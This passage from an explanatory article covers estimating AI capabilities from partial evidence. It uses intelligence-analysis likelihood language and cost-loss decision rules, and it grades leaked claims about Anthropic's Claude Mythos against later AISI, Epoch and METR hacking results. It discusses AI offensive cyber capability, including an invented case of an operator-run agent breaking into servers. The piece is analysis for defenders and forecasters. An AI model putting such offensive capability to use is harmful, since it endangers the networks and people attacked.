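√(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄*)²)

where *x̄* is the average log size of the reference models. With 93 models, a new one three standard deviations from the average gets an interval only about 5% wider than one at the average. The formula allows for error in the line's position and slope but assumes that it stays straight.

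Li's line puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, but only two of its reference models have more than about a trillion. If each tenfold increase in size added 10 points instead of 16 beyond the largest reference model, the same score would imply 8.9 trillion. Some flattening is plausible because the easiest questions can't separate models that already answer nearly all of them correctly, but no open model is large enough to test for it.

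### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when they report on weapons or plans they have seen only in part. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets rules for them in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which fixes the meaning of words for likelihood.

| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
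| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Giving words such as "likely" a fixed probability range makes judgements testable in the same way as intervals. If "likely" means 55% to 80%, then over many reports, that share of the things an analyst called likely should turn out to be true.

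Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

Two estimators can give the same likelihood but have reason to hold it with different confidence. Suppose one gives a new model a 70% chance of being able to do a task because 7 of 10 similar models could do it, and another gives the same 70% because 700 of 1,000 could. The second has good reason to be more confident, because a few new results would change that estimate less. If the next ten similar models all fail, the first estimate falls to 35% and the second only to 69%.

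According to a research brief from the US National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies have used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive never defined them. An estimator who uses a label such as "moderate confidence" should therefore also describe the evidence behind it, so that readers can judge how strong that evidence is.

Directive 203 also tells analysts to separate information from assumptions, consider other explanations, and name the signs that would change their judgement. In the invented case, suppose the two weight files closely match a public model. The whole estimate then depends on the assumption that this model powered the agent, but the operators could have stored the files on the server and used a different model through an online service. The investigators' report might contain these judgements, with invented likelihoods.

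| Judgement | Likelihood | Basis for confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files come from an altered copy of the public model | Almost certain | High: both files match it, layer by layer | Evidence that the match test fails on models of this design |
| The agent ran on that model | Likely | Moderate: the files and log were on one server, but the log names no model | Payments to an online service, or writing speeds the server couldn't reach |
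| The system could break into another server of that kind within a day | Likely | Moderate: one confirmed success after 30 failures, with an unknown amount of human help | Records of the operators' messages |
| It could get into the payroll database within a week | Roughly even chance | Low: one 20-minute attempt, in a log covering a twelfth of the operation | The database's own records, or a test of the completed system |

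Investigators can use the last column to decide which records to look for next, and readers can use it to update the estimate themselves if one of those records appears. A range alone wouldn't allow either, and a single number would be worse, because readers couldn't tell whether a later result contradicted the estimate or fell well within its error.

Estimators can use wide ranges to avoid blame. If one reports that a system's chance of success is between 1% and 99%, no result will prove the estimate wrong. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so the range should come with a best estimate and a stated probability.

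### When to act on the upper end

A reader who has to decide what to do often needs less precision than the estimator tries to provide. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the system has the ability in question and someone uses it. If *p* is the probability of that loss, the precaution is worth its cost on average when

*p* > *C*/*L*

In the invented case, suppose locking down the payroll database would cost $50,000 and a theft of its contents would cost $2 million. The company should act if the chance of a theft is more than 2.5%. It should lock down the database now, even if it thinks the system probably can't get in.

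The upper end of an estimate therefore matters most when the possible loss is much larger than the cost of preventing it. It also matters more if the harm would be permanent and the precaution is easy to reverse. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if little can go wrong in the meantime. If the company puts the chance of a theft in the next week at 5%, waiting that week has an expected cost of $100,000, twice the price of the precaution.

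One objection is that this reasoning exaggerates every threat. Upper bounds rise as evidence becomes scarcer, so always acting on them would mean responding most strongly to the systems people know least about. It would also give companies a reason to make alarming claims about their models' capabilities, which can serve as advertising. A forum post, *Against credulous AI hype*, argues that people should treat model releases and their documentation mainly as advertising to customers and investors.

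The exaggeration grows when a reader adds up the upper estimates for several threats. Suppose an organisation faces 20 independent threats, each with an expected loss of 1 and an upper estimate of 3, which the loss has a 5% chance of exceeding. The upper estimates add up to 60, but if the losses are roughly normal, the total has only a 5% chance of exceeding about 29, because the losses are very unlikely to all reach their upper estimates together. The figure of 60 would be realistic only if the threats had a common cause, such as one capable model behind all of them.

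The objection works against a rule of always assuming the worst. It is weaker against comparing *p* with *C*/*L*, since an unsupported claim may leave *p* too low to justify an expensive response. But the comparison requires a fairly good estimate of a small probability, which partial evidence rarely provides. If a precaution is worth paying for only when *p* is above 2.5%, an estimator who can't tell 1% from 5% can't say whether the company should pay for it.

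Some precautions are sensible even when the capability estimate is uncertain. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended regular security updates, access controls and thorough logging. AISI says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the basic scheme it recommends protects against common attacks whether or not they involve AI. More disruptive measures, such as taking a service offline, need better evidence.

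### Grading the Claude Mythos leak

The March 2026 leak is a rare case where outsiders had to judge a model from documents and could check the claims within weeks. According to The Decoder, a faulty default setting had made nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic documents public. They included two versions of the same draft announcement, which used different names for the model, Mythos and Capybara.

The drafts claimed that the model scored much higher on tests than Claude Opus 4.6, was "larger and more intelligent" than the Opus series, and was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". They warned that later models would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. They also described the model as very expensive to run and outlined a slow release, starting with a small group of customers who would evaluate its use in cybersecurity.

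It was almost certain that Mythos existed, because Anthropic confirmed it. Mythos was also likely to be larger than Opus, although the drafts gave no parameter count. Anthropic wrote in them that the model was expensive, which a company is unlikely to invent about its own product. The model probably also scored higher on Anthropic's own tests. The evidence that it was far ahead of every other model was much weaker, because Anthropic could not test its rivals' unreleased models and no outsider had yet published a test of Mythos.

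More information didn't immediately produce agreement. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours. Donahue used a line relating general capability scores to METR's time horizons. The line fitted 14 earlier reasoning models with an *R*² of 0.977. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours for the same model.

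A horizon above 40 hours was also likely according to that analysis, partly because Mythos had completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert longer than that. With only three tasks, though, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 21% to 94%. The close fit of Donahue's line wasn't decisive either, because his prediction was for a model more capable than any used to draw the line.

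AISI's first independent results came in April. Its test range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It didn't complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system. It got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

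AISI worded its conclusion as a lower bound, saying that Mythos was "at least capable" of attacking small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Performance was also still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised the scores.

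By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched that result, completing "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. A chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* shows both models averaging about 22 steps. But AISI had meanwhile received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

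The newer Mythos's six successes against GPT-5.5's three are weak evidence by themselves that Mythos is better. If the two were equally good, Mythos would lead by at least that much about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real difference more likely, because no other model had completed that range.

AISI couldn't measure the lead with its shorter hacking tasks because the newest models succeeded almost every time on even the longest of them, only six of which would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI could tell that both models were above its earlier trend, but not how far above, or whether a faster trend had begun.

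In June, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one scale for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), using the same approach as its general index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but both estimates depend on the same trend line, so an error in its position would shift both and change the gap between them much less.

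Epoch AI also explains why people disagreed about the lead. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, which was about as good. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would hardly show.

Most of the benchmarks on Epoch AI's scale measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. The evidence that Mythos was far ahead at finding flaws is much weaker. Among 21 organisations that had used Mythos to check their software, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme also offered up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

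Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Other users, however, found that it raised few false alarms, which saves people time even if the model finds no more flaws than earlier tools.

There is less evidence about capabilities outside hacking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Donahue's figure of 16 matches the lower bound of the estimate, and 87 is outside the interval. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the result doesn't show which forecast was closer. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is also inside the interval, so METR's result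 alone is weak evidence of a dramatic improvement.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus argued that people had read far too much into METR's graph. He considered Mythos close to the existing trend in general capability. According to ClawdBytes' secondhand summary of the same title (2026), this view came from Ramez Naam, who rescaled Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to match Epoch AI's public figures. On that scale, Mythos was on trend and level with GPT-5.4.

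This can be true even if Mythos was far above the trend in hacking. The general index covers many kinds of task, so an unusual strength in one may have little effect on it. The calculation also relied partly on Anthropic's internal figures, so it isn't fully independent.

According to ClawdBytes, Marcus attributed much of the improvement to tools such as code interpreters rather than to a larger model. This distinction matters for predicting what more training would achieve, but much less for judging what the system can do, because an attacker would use the tools too.

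| Claim in the drafts | Careful reading in March | Later evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had trained a new model | Almost certain | Selected organisations got access on 7 April | True |
| It was larger than the Opus models | Likely, by an unknown amount | Test scores don't measure size | Unverified |
| It scored much higher than Opus 4.6 | Likely on Anthropic's own tests | 22 steps against 16 on AISI's range; at least 16 hours against about 12 on METR's tasks | Supported for hacking, less clear elsewhere |
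| It was far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities | Possible, but with only Anthropic's word for it | GPT-5.5 matched the early version by May; the released version still led at exploiting flaws in June | True for exploiting flaws, unclear for finding them |
| Later models would outpace defenders | A forecast with no supporting data | GPT-5.5 soon completed the same range, but the range had no defenders | Partly supported |
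| Release would be slow and limited | Likely | Access began with selected organisations | True |

The claim to be far ahead is the hardest to grade because the drafts didn't define it. To make it testable, they would have had to name a test, a margin and a date. For example, they could have claimed that no rival would complete "The Last Ones" as often as Mythos before June. GPT-5.5 would have disproved that claim within about two months of the leak if it referred to the version of Mythos that AISI tested in April, but the claim would have held for the version Anthropic released that month.
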